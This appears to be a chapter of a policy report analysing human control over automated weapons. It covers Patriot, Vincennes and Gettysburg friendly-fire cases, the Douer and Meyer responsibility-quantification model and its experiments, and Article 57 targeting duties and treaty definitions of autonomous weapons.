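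US Patriots carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of engagements were fratricides, or attacks on one's own side. The rate per friendly flight was far lower. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots engaged friendly aircraft on two of them, or one in 20,500. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so a very low error rate per flight still produced a large share of wrong shots. With the same error rate, the same nine missiles and twice as many flights, one would expect four fratricides in 13 engagements, or 31%.

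Hawley traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers didn't fully fix the problem, and the Army didn't cover it in crews' training. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 then encouraged commanders to trust the automatic mode. Training relied on drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing with a similar diagnosis. Officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

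The laboratory made two main recommendations. The Army should re-examine its automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers made the final firing decision rather than uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation. It should also develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, along with working IFF and better data links between air defence systems.

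The Air Force had already made the most drastic change after the second shootdown, when it withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. This added a person at the decision stage who might have a wider view of the airspace. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thought the change had in effect taken Patriot out of combat. The change wasn't tested during the war because no more Iraqi missiles came.

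The Army later tried a fire coordination centre, where a larger team at battalion level, instead of two people in a van, would make engagement decisions. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question a classification. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and Hawley thought crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

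In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, similar fratricides were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test can't separate the effects of the software from those of the training. Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he also had a stake in the diagnosis. But the British board and the Defense Science Board criticised the training too, which makes it unlikely that he was merely confirming an old opinion.

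### What the Vincennes displayed and what its crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying about 290 people. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines a radar with computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare what it had measured with what the crew reported.

According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the tapes show that the aircraft was inside its assigned airway, transmitting a civilian IFF code and climbing continuously until the missiles hit it. The ship's crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

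The F-14 label came from an operator using a separate IFF console, which briefly picked up a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had pointed the console at the airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and had to move its range setting by hand to follow the airliner. The weather was carrying signals unusually far, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis radar system never linked that code to the airliner.

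The reports of a descent are harder to explain. An operator repeatedly announced that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the operator's console should have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of them. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening misperceive information that doesn't fit.

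According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. The captain asked about 4474 and was told, correctly, that it was descending, but that number now belonged to the jet. This could explain at least one of the false reports. If so, Aegis made the mistake easier to make, though that wouldn't excuse the failure to check the console.

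The large screens in front of the captain couldn't show altitude in real time. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed but recommended changing its displays to make crucial information stand out.

Aegis had the correct altitude and transponder code for the aircraft, so the failure at the analysis stage was mainly the crew's. The system's design contributed, because it was not built to identify the type of aircraft. The captain then decided to fire and turned the firing key. He had less than a minute to make the final decision while also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the aircraft had not answered repeated radio warnings.

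Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the outcome, since an attacking aircraft could also have been climbing at that distance. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been "pivotal". Events on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, support Crist to some extent. Cox writes that its commander saw the steady climb and the lack of fighter radar signals, and judged the aircraft to be an airliner. The commander assumed the Vincennes had better information, so didn't pass this on. But unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the altitude report.

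### USS Gettysburg in 2024

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

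The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks, and Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over and didn't know about the IFF fault. The returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the fleet.

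As with the Tornado, missing IFF information led to a wrong identification, which a person then acted on. The press accounts don't establish how far software contributed to the label "cruise missile", so the analysis grade is uncertain. The captain made the decision to fire. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' view that this decision was wrong given "the totality of information available". Other data indicated that the jets were friendly, and the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of its strike group. After the first report of friendly fire, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire.

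*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's press summary, attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion across the group. These human failings may well have been decisive, but the crew had also lost IFF, one of its main means of recognising a friendly aircraft, and the summary doesn't mention it. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

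### The errors that crews caught

Accident reports alone cannot show how often operators catch a wrong label, because when an operator catches one and holds fire, there is no wreckage and often no inquiry. Patriot crews would have shot down the same two friendly aircraft in 2003 whether the software mislabelled only those two or mislabelled 200 and the crews caught 198. The human check would have failed every time in the first case and worked 99% of the time in the second.

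The Defense Science Board's figures don't show which is closer to the truth. The Board estimated that 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, but its public summary gives no count of wrong labels. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991. Riggs (2004) reported in *Blue On Blue* that a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen friendly aircraft appear as incoming missiles months before the shootdowns, and that the Army hadn't alerted other crews. These reports suggest that wrong labels were more common than wrong shots, but they don't show how much more common.

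The Vincennes case has the same gap. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in one week that July. A crew that mistook one for a fighter and soon corrected the error would have had little reason to report it. Investigators did learn of a near-collision that June, which happened after an American warship ordered a British Airways flight to turn. Dubai's controllers had filed a formal protest.

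These accidents can show how an error gets past a person, but not how often people stop one. They also can't show that a crew would have done better with less automation, because nobody knows how many friendly aircraft a fully manual crew would have shot down in the same war.

### Would a profile have given warning?

The table gives approximate profiles for the four accidents. Patriot gets a 2 for analysis because crews could question a classification, although the Army had not properly taught them to. The Vincennes gets a 0 for analysis because people labeled the aircraft an F-14, even though Aegis calculated its speed and altitude.

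| Accident | First known failure | Source of the wrong label | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No IFF reply | Software | 2 or 3 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False track, or a mislabelled jet | Software | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 for the track, 3 for the jet if the track was false | 2 |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Military code linked to the wrong aircraft | Crew | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
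| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty IFF and data link | Crew, possibly with software | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |

In three of the four accidents, the people formally in charge decided to fire on a target that had been wrongly identified. The target seemed to be a missile or fighter about to attack them, and self-defence rules had largely settled in advance whether to fire. Another approval would have helped only if the person giving it had different information or reason to doubt the identification. In the fourth accident, the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director gave the order that released the missile but didn't mean to attack.

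A profile would have given some warning about Patriot. A 2 for analysis next to a 1 or 2 for decision selection indicates that a person may be approving, or failing to veto, an attack based on a label they haven't checked. But Patriots with much the same profile also engaged nine real missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The profile could show a weakness but not predict when that weakness would lead to an accident.

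A profile of the Vincennes would have been falsely reassuring. Its zeros for analysis and decision would suggest careful human control, but the people doing that work made the fatal mistake. More automation of the analysis stage might have helped, for example an alert that the supposed attacker was still climbing. A profile of the Gettysburg would not have shown the ship's most urgent problem, because the grades are the same whether or not the IFF works.

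Training, time pressure and command culture better explain why the crews didn't catch the errors. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but the Army had trained them to use it to fire, not to question the symbol on their screen. Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew effectively turns a supervised weapon into a fully automated one. A weapon graded 1 or 2 for decision selection then works like one graded 3.

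Still, poor training is an easy explanation after an accident. Other Patriot crews had similar training and didn't shoot down an aircraft. They may have been more careful, or they may never have met a silent aircraft descending towards them. Better training also wouldn't have given the crew the missing IFF reply, and without other information even a perfectly trained crew would have had to guess.

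A profile of the battery that shot down the Tornado would have been more useful if it had listed what the crew could use to check a target's label, and whether each check was working that night. It would have shown that nobody had loaded one type of IFF code, and that the battery had no direct link to battalion headquarters and no data from other radars. A commander who read this would have had good reason to restrict the battery's permission to fire in self-defence before the Tornado returned.

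## Calculating how much the person contributes

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from a symbol on their screen. An autonomy profile shows that the crew made the decision, but not how much they added to the software's assessment. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate that contribution, with an autonomous weapon as its main example.

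### From four stages to one fraction

Douer and Meyer started from the four stages of the 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues. In the first three stages, the person and the machine can each produce readings of the object, then probabilities for what it might be, then a preferred action. In the fourth stage, the two preferred actions lead to a single outcome. The person's share is the part of that outcome that nobody could predict from the machine's readings, probabilities and preferred action.

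The calculation uses entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. An event with a 1% chance has an entropy of about 0.08, because someone who always guesses "no" will nearly always be right. For an event with probability *p*, the formula is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

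For a weapon whose software sorts objects into targets and non-targets, the person's share simplifies to:

Resp = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's classification and Z is whether the object is engaged. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z for someone who hasn't seen the classification, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after they see it. Resp is 0 if the classification always determines the outcome and 1 if it doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

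Suppose the machine examines 100 objects and labels 40 of them as targets. One operator follows the labels closely, and another often departs from them:

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Engages, of the 40 labelled as targets | 38 | 24 |
| Engages, of the other 60 | 1 | 3 |
| Uncertainty before seeing the labels, H(Z) | 0.965 bits | 0.841 bits |
| Uncertainty after seeing the labels | 0.188 bits | 0.560 bits |
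| Resp | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The first operator engages 39 of the 100 objects, so without the labels the uncertainty about each outcome is 0.965 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. The operator departs from the label for 5% of the labelled targets (0.286 bits) and for one in 60 of the rest (0.122 bits). Weighting these by 40% and 60% gives 0.188 bits of uncertainty once the labels are known. Dividing by 0.965 gives 0.19, the share of the original uncertainty that remains.

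Both operators could use the same weapon with the same profile, such as (2,2,1,2), since each approves every attack. An armed force could use a log of labels and decisions to tell the operators apart. The log would need to cover a period in which neither the operators' habits nor the software changed much, because the formula assumes stable probabilities.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

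Douer and Meyer used signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments pick out targets among similar objects, to calculate how much an ideal operator would contribute. In this theory, every object gives a reading, such as how closely its outline resembles a rocket launcher. Targets tend to give higher readings than non-targets, but the two sets of readings overlap.

Detection sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, measured in standard deviations. A detector with a sensitivity of 0 can't tell them apart. The response criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the detector calls something a target. At a criterion of 1, the detector calls something a target whenever a target is more likely than a non-target to produce the reading. At a criterion of 10, a target must be ten times as likely to produce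 it. In targeting software, the confidence threshold serves as the response criterion.

The table shows three detectors that Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, later used in experiments:

| Sensitivity | Criterion | Targets it labels correctly | Non-targets it labels as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 13% |
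| 2.3 | 0.03 | 99.6% | 65% |

The second detector is better than the first. The third is as sensitive as the second but is set to miss almost nothing, so it raises many more false alarms.

The best criterion depends on how common targets are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20% of objects are targets, non-targets are four times as common. If attacking a non-target is also ten times as bad as missing a target, the best criterion is 4 × 10 = 40.

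An operator who sees the machine's label should use a different criterion for attacking depending on the label. If 40% of objects are targets, a "target" label from the second detector raises the probability that an object is a target to 82%, and a "non-target" label lowers it to 9%. The operator should therefore need less evidence of their own to attack an object labelled "target" than one labelled "non-target". These criteria should move further apart as the machine gets better, until the operator's own observations almost never change the outcome.

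### The ideal operator's share

In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the person's share falls as the machine becomes more sensitive relative to the person. The share is below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the machine is less than a third as sensitive as the person, the person's share is almost 100%.

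When the person and the machine are equally good detectors, the person's share of the outcome is between 40% and 60% if both are accurate. The share is higher if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the person little reason to change their mind.

These results assume that the person and the machine weigh mistakes in the same way. If the machine is three times as sensitive but its criterion is more than ten times higher or lower than the person's, the person's share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An officer who cares much more about civilian deaths than the software's designers did should therefore overrule the software often, even if it is far better at recognising vehicles.

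Douer and Meyer also found that a person can contribute the same share whether they are in the loop or on the loop. In both cases the person decides about every object and has the final word, so the same equations describe both.

This equality depends on the person having enough time to decide, and the model doesn't account for time limits. Suppose the second operator from the example faces 200 objects, 80 of them labelled as targets, but has time to consider only half of each group. If the operator is in the loop, the weapon doesn't carry out the attacks left unconsidered, so it engages 27 objects and Resp is 0.79. If the operator is on the loop, those attacks go ahead, so the weapon engages 67 objects and Resp is 0.42. The difference between grades 1 and 2 for decision selection therefore matters most when the operator is overloaded.

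Douer and Meyer concluded that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They expected future weapons to outperform people at tasks such as telling combatants from civilians, and foresaw a choice between removing the operator and limiting the technology. They argued that keeping people in the loop as machines improve would probably only satisfy a rule formally. But under their model, another option is to give the operator information the machine lacks. An officer with a report from a patrol near the road may contribute a good deal even if the software is much better at analyzing video.

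### Students with a red and green light

Real operators may not behave like ideal ones, so Douer and Meyer ran two experiments at Tel Aviv University. In the first, 60 students acted as factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of different heights and had to decide whether each came from a taller, defective group or a shorter, intact one. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each rectangle.

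The researchers set each student's sensitivity at 1 or 2.3 by changing how much the two groups overlapped. Every student worked with a machine of each sensitivity for 100 trials, and the first 50 were mainly practice. In the second experiment, 30 students with a sensitivity of 1 used two machines with a sensitivity of 2.3. One had the criterion that suited the students' payoffs, and the other was set to raise far more false alarms.

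| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Machine's criterion | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1 | 47% | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 12% | 46% and 43% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 73% | 85% |

The fourth row has two measured values because both experiments included that combination. Across the six group averages, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.98, so the two rise together, though their values can still differ. The prediction was furthest off when a weak observer used a strong machine, the case that matters most for advanced targeting software. The students contributed nearly four times as much as an ideal operator would have.

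Their extra contribution made the results worse. In the first experiment, these students and their machine together reached an effective sensitivity of 2.0, while the machine alone had 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. In the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people made the opposite mistake and gave too much weight to random advice.

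The students also rated how much they had relied on each machine. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with low sensitivity put their own contribution at 4.3 with the weak machine and 2.5 with the accurate one. The groups' average ratings correlated strongly with their measured shares (0.94). But in a further analysis, the ratings were more strongly linked to how good students thought the machine was than to how much they had contributed. If that is also true of soldiers, praising a system to its crew could make them feel less responsible for its attacks, even if their contribution hasn't changed.

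Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated two of the combinations with 30 pairs of students, in which one student worked and the other watched. The person's predicted share was 69% with the weaker machine, where the measured share was 81%, and 12% with the accurate one, where the measured share was 49%. The published averages imply that students using the accurate machine judged about 81% of items correctly, compared with 87% if they had copied it.

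These experiments show that a poor observer may keep interfering with a good machine. The participants were students, mostly in engineering, who did one simple task and learned after every trial whether they had been right. An analyst who rarely finds out whether a strike hit the right person has much less chance to learn when to trust the software.

### Errors, agreement and rare vetoes

A high Resp can come from skill or from carelessness. Suppose an operator tosses a coin for each of the 100 objects and engages 20 of the 40 labelled targets and 30 of the other 60. The operator's choices are then independent of the labels, so Resp is 1, the highest possible value. The formula also doesn't account for whether an object really was a target, so the second operator's 16 refusals give the same 0.67 whether the objects were buses or rocket launchers.

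In the theoretical calculations, Douer and Meyer avoid this problem by assuming a perfectly rational operator who knows the machine's error rates and departs from its label only for good reason. They also assume that the person's information is uncorrelated with the machine's. An officer who watches the same video as the software may be fooled by the same decoy, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the model implies. A share measured from real decisions combines good judgement, bad judgement and slips of the hand, so it should be reported with an accuracy figure.

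A low Resp is just as ambiguous. Douer and Meyer repeat an example from Horowitz and Scharre, in which an operator in an isolated room authorises a shot by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. That operator's Resp is 0, but so is the Resp of an officer who studies the raw footage of all 100 objects and independently reaches the machine's conclusion each time. The officer would have made the same decisions without the machine, while the operator would have had no basis for deciding. Resp measures only the person's *unique* contribution, and an accurate person can add little to what an accurate machine already supplies.

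Rare vetoes also add little to Resp. If software labels 400 of 1,000 objects as targets and an officer approves all but one, Resp is about 0.01, even though the one refusal may have saved a bus full of children. Entropy depends on how often events occur, not on how much they matter, so a safeguard against rare disasters will always score low.

Other measures handle some of these cases better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it could reduce expected loss if used optimally. If the signal is the operator's own information, the coin toss would have no value and the evidence that saved the bus would have a great deal. But the calculation requires assigning a numerical loss to each kind of mistake, including civilian deaths. It also requires reliable data on what the objects actually were, which a force may not have even after a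 strike.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines a person's contribution to AI-assisted writing as the share of the information in the finished text that comes from their input. A similar ratio for targeting could treat the officer's own assessment as the input. The careful officer would then score 1 and the operator in the isolated room would score 0. To calculate this ratio, the force would have to record each officer's assessment before showing them the machine's label, which might be good practice anyway.

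### Judging a single attack

Resp is an average over many decisions, so an inquiry can't use it to judge a single shootdown. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore added two measures for single events.

The first measure concerns the information behind the decision and compares three sets of probabilities: one based only on what the person observed, one based only on the machine's output, and one based on the best combination of both. The person's share is high if the combined probabilities are close to their own and far from the machine's. If both sources give the same probabilities, the share is 0.5. If the person observed nothing, it is 0. Unlike the average measure, this one distinguishes the careful officer from the one who just presses the button.

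The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. It equals 1 for the action with the best expected result and falls towards 0 for worse ones.

Douer and Meyer give an example in which 20% of objects are signals, the things a detector should find. A machine reports that an object is a signal, which by itself would make the probability that it is one 72%. The person's own observation by itself would make it 1%, and the two combined make it 8%. The person's share of the information is 79%, even though the machine is the more sensitive of the two. The person rejects the object, which turns out to be a signal. The rejection still scores 1 for reasonableness because it was the better choice on the evidence, although a choice like this will be wrong 8% of the time.

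The crew that shot down the Tornado had little information of their own, so their share would probably be close to zero. Calculating it would require knowing what they saw and how much weight it deserved, but investigators usually know only what people did and what they later recalled.

Another weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units used for the payoffs. If the better action is worth 1 unit more than the other, the worse one scores 0.37. In units a tenth of the size, the same difference becomes 10 and the score falls to 0.00005. The score reliably identifies the best action, but its intermediate values mean little without an agreed scale.

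### Contribution and blame

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the original measure to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. The alarm is correct 99.975% of the time. An operator who suspects a false alarm can walk to the tank and look, but the production delay costs 750 shekels. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels.

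The operators estimated that their memory of which tanks were full was right 90% of the time. Even if an operator believes a tank is full, the probability that it is empty is 99.8%. The expected loss is about 11 shekels from flushing the tank and 748 from going to check it. An ideal operator therefore always obeys the alarm and has a Resp of 0.

The researchers then told five employees a story about an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought this person bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. Douer and colleagues call these ratings anecdotal but warn that managers may unfairly blame people who were right to trust a machine.

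The managers had a point, however. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours, so the alarm was almost certainly false. Obeying the alarm can be the right policy on average, but that is a poor excuse when the operator could have discovered the error by quickly calling the supervisor. A battery commander who had time and a working radio but fired on a symbol without calling headquarters could face the same criticism.

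The student pairs provide better evidence about how observers judge operators. Both the students who worked and those who watched thought the person contributed less with the accurate machine. But the workers' average rating of their own contribution fell further, from 4.5 to 2.5, than the observers' rating of it, which fell from 4.2 to 3.1. Douer and Meyer suggest that managers may similarly underestimate the machine's contribution.

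People don't assign blame only by causal influence. In three studies, reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 people descriptions of humans and machines acting together, including in military decisions. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. By that standard, an officer who skips a required check deserves blame even if the check would have changed nothing, while one who contributed a lot but followed every rule may deserve none.

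Resp also compares only the operator with the machine. In the Tornado shootdown, the formula would credit the machine with the effect of classification criteria written by people far from the battery. A low share for the operator therefore doesn't mean people had little influence on the attack. Legal responsibility depends on duties as well as causes, so it may fall on a commander who never saw the screen.

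## What the law of armed conflict requires at each stage

A person who contributes almost nothing to an attack can still break the law by approving it, because legal responsibility depends on that person's duties. The most important duties for targeting are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but customary law also requires countries outside it to verify their targets, as Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

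### Duties before and during an attack

Each duty in Article 57 belongs mainly to one stage, although people usually need information from earlier stages to carry it out.

| Duty | Main stage | What a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Information analysis | Evidence about the target and a way to judge its reliability |
| Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise harm to civilians | Decision selection | A choice of weapons, and knowledge of who is nearby |
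| Don't launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality) | Decision selection | An estimate of both the harm and the advantage |
| If several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians | Decision selection | More than one verified target |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm would be excessive | Up to and during action implementation | Fresh information and a way to stop the weapon |

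Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, choose the weapon and judge proportionality. It doesn't limit the duty to cancel or suspend an attack to those people, so that duty can also apply to a pilot who notices on the final approach that the target is an ambulance.

None of these duties falls on a machine. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which has been drafting rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), provisionally agreed in its *Rolling text* (2025) that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. The group has since replaced that draft.

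If software labels a truck as an enemy vehicle, the officer must still do everything feasible to verify the target, because the label is only evidence. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The difference between grades 2 and 3 for information analysis therefore matters legally. If an officer has ten minutes and can open the footage behind a label, checking it is feasible, and failing to do so may break the law. If the software has deleted the footage, the officer is harder to blame for not checking it.

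That doesn't make every attack based on a label nobody can check lawful. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires them to treat that person as one, so the officer may have to refuse the attack. The people who chose software that deletes its footage may also have to answer for that choice. By contrast, according to the Israeli officers who described Lavender, its reviewers could have looked at more intelligence. The legal question is then whether reviewers who checked for 20 seconds did everything feasible, and the fact that a person approved each name doesn't settle it.

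A drone that has lost its radio link has a grade of 3 for action implementation, so nobody can call it off if the duty to cancel an attack arises. This doesn't make the drone unlawful, since nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a Harpy can circle for nine hours, which leaves much more time for an ambulance to park beside the target radar. A legal adviser therefore needs to know both the weapon's grade and how long nobody will be able to recall it.

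### Verifying the particular target

Sari divides verification into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and picking out the particular person or object to attack. The table applies these elements to three attacks with weapons described earlier.

| Element | Drone that locks onto a truck | Targeting software and crewed aircraft | Original Harpy |
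|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Operator | Software | Planners choose the area and the seeker scans it |
| Assessing reliability | Operator | Nobody, unless the officer has another source | Engineers and planners, before launch |
| Determining legal status | Operator | Officer, relying on the software's label | Planners, for a whole type of radar |
| Picking out the object | Operator | Software | Seeker |

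The drone's operator completes all four elements before giving up control, so the drone's profile of (0,0,0,3) is fairly easy to reconcile with the duty to verify. The (3,3,1,0) attack is harder to reconcile, even though an officer approves the target and an aircrew releases the bomb. The officer can decide that an enemy supply truck is a lawful target, but can't establish that the target is an enemy supply truck.

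Verification has to concern the particular object. Sari points out that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives isn't enough, because the object a sensor has detected may be a lorry. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar approach. In *Strugar*, a case about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, its judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, its appeal judges refused to accept that the kind of area in which attacks took place made them lawful. By the same reasoning, drawing a search box around an area full of enemy forces doesn't verify everything inside it.

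The Harpy is a difficult case because its crew may launch it without knowing which radar it will hit. Sari reads the Red Cross (ICRC) as requiring operators to finish verifying the target before they launch such a weapon, but argues that they can't, because the duty concerns the object actually attacked and lasts until the weapon finds it. On this view, a machine does part of the verification after the crew has lost control, when it compares a signal with the stored frequencies. That is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that people must never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

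The disagreement matters less if the planners can settle the legal question in advance. They might determine that every air defence radar of a certain type is a military objective, which leaves the weapon only the factual question of whether a radar is of that type. They can't do the same for buses, because a bus's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then went back to carrying civilians.

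The ICRC therefore asked the expert group to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack. Earlier drafts had included the restriction on objects, but the group removed it. An autonomy profile wouldn't include either limit because it doesn't record what a weapon attacks.

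Proportionality depends on verification too. The rule applies only to attacks on military objectives, so Sari concludes that operators can't complete the proportionality assessment at launch if they haven't finished verifying the target. They can reduce the uncertainty by choosing an area and a time in which even the worst likely outcome would be acceptable. The *Rolling text* recommends limits of this kind on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. But civilians may move into an area that was empty at launch. A 2021 SIPRI study that Sari cites left open how long an advance assessment remains valid and whether someone has to update it.

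### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

A treaty on autonomous weapons would need to specify which weapons it covers. The main definitions name different functions, so they cover different profiles.

US Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. The full definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override, so it covers weapons with a 2 or 3 for both decision selection and action implementation. It doesn't mention the two information stages.

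The ICRC calls selecting and attacking targets "critical functions", and its current definition also covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. But its understanding of "select" has varied. According to Sari, in 2015 the term included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, so it also covered the first two stages.

The UN expert group adopted a third definition on 4 September 2026, quoted in another piece by Sari, the EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that, without help from its operator, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life by doing so.

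The group had spent years changing the list of functions and the words joining them. A hypothetical drone swarm with the profile (2,1,3,3) illustrates the effect of those changes. Its software steers the cameras and suggests labels for vehicles, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. The drones then choose which of the confirmed vehicles to attack, and nobody can veto the choice or abort the attack. In the table, a 2 or 3 counts as "without intervention", as it does under the US directive.

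| Functions named | Source | Stages that need a 2 or 3 | Profiles covered, out of 256 | Drone without a link (0,0,0,3) | Software and crewed strike (3,3,1,0) | Swarm (2,1,3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, selection *or* engagement | Expert group, 2019 | Analysis, decision or action | 224 | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Identify *and/or* select, and engage | Expert group's draft, November 2024 | Action, and either analysis or decision | 96 | No | No | Yes |
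| Select *and* engage | US directive; ICRC; expert group's draft, May 2025 | Decision and action | 64 | No | No | Probably |
| Identify, select *and* engage | Expert group, 2026 | Analysis, decision and action | 32 | No | No | Probably not |

All four versions cover the Harpy. The 2019 version would cover the crewed strike only if the software and the aircraft counted as one weapon system. The ICRC's definition belongs in the third row if "select" means only choosing a target, but it might cover fewer profiles if "select" also means searching for and identifying the target.

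Adding "identify" to "select and engage" halves the number of profiles covered, from 64 to 32, but would probably exclude far fewer than half of the real weapons. The 32 excluded profiles have a 0 or 1 for information analysis and a 2 or 3 for decision selection and action implementation. Few known weapons fit these profiles, because a machine that chooses its own targets usually has to recognise them first.

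The condition about loss of life may not exclude much. Lundgren and Wood object that "capable of" makes the expert group's definition too broad, because even a weapon designed only to destroy equipment can kill people if debris falls on a town. Both "capable of" and the US directive's "can" refer to what a weapon is able to do, so a Super aEgis II turret that can fire by itself would fall under both definitions even while its operator is using the password-protected mode.

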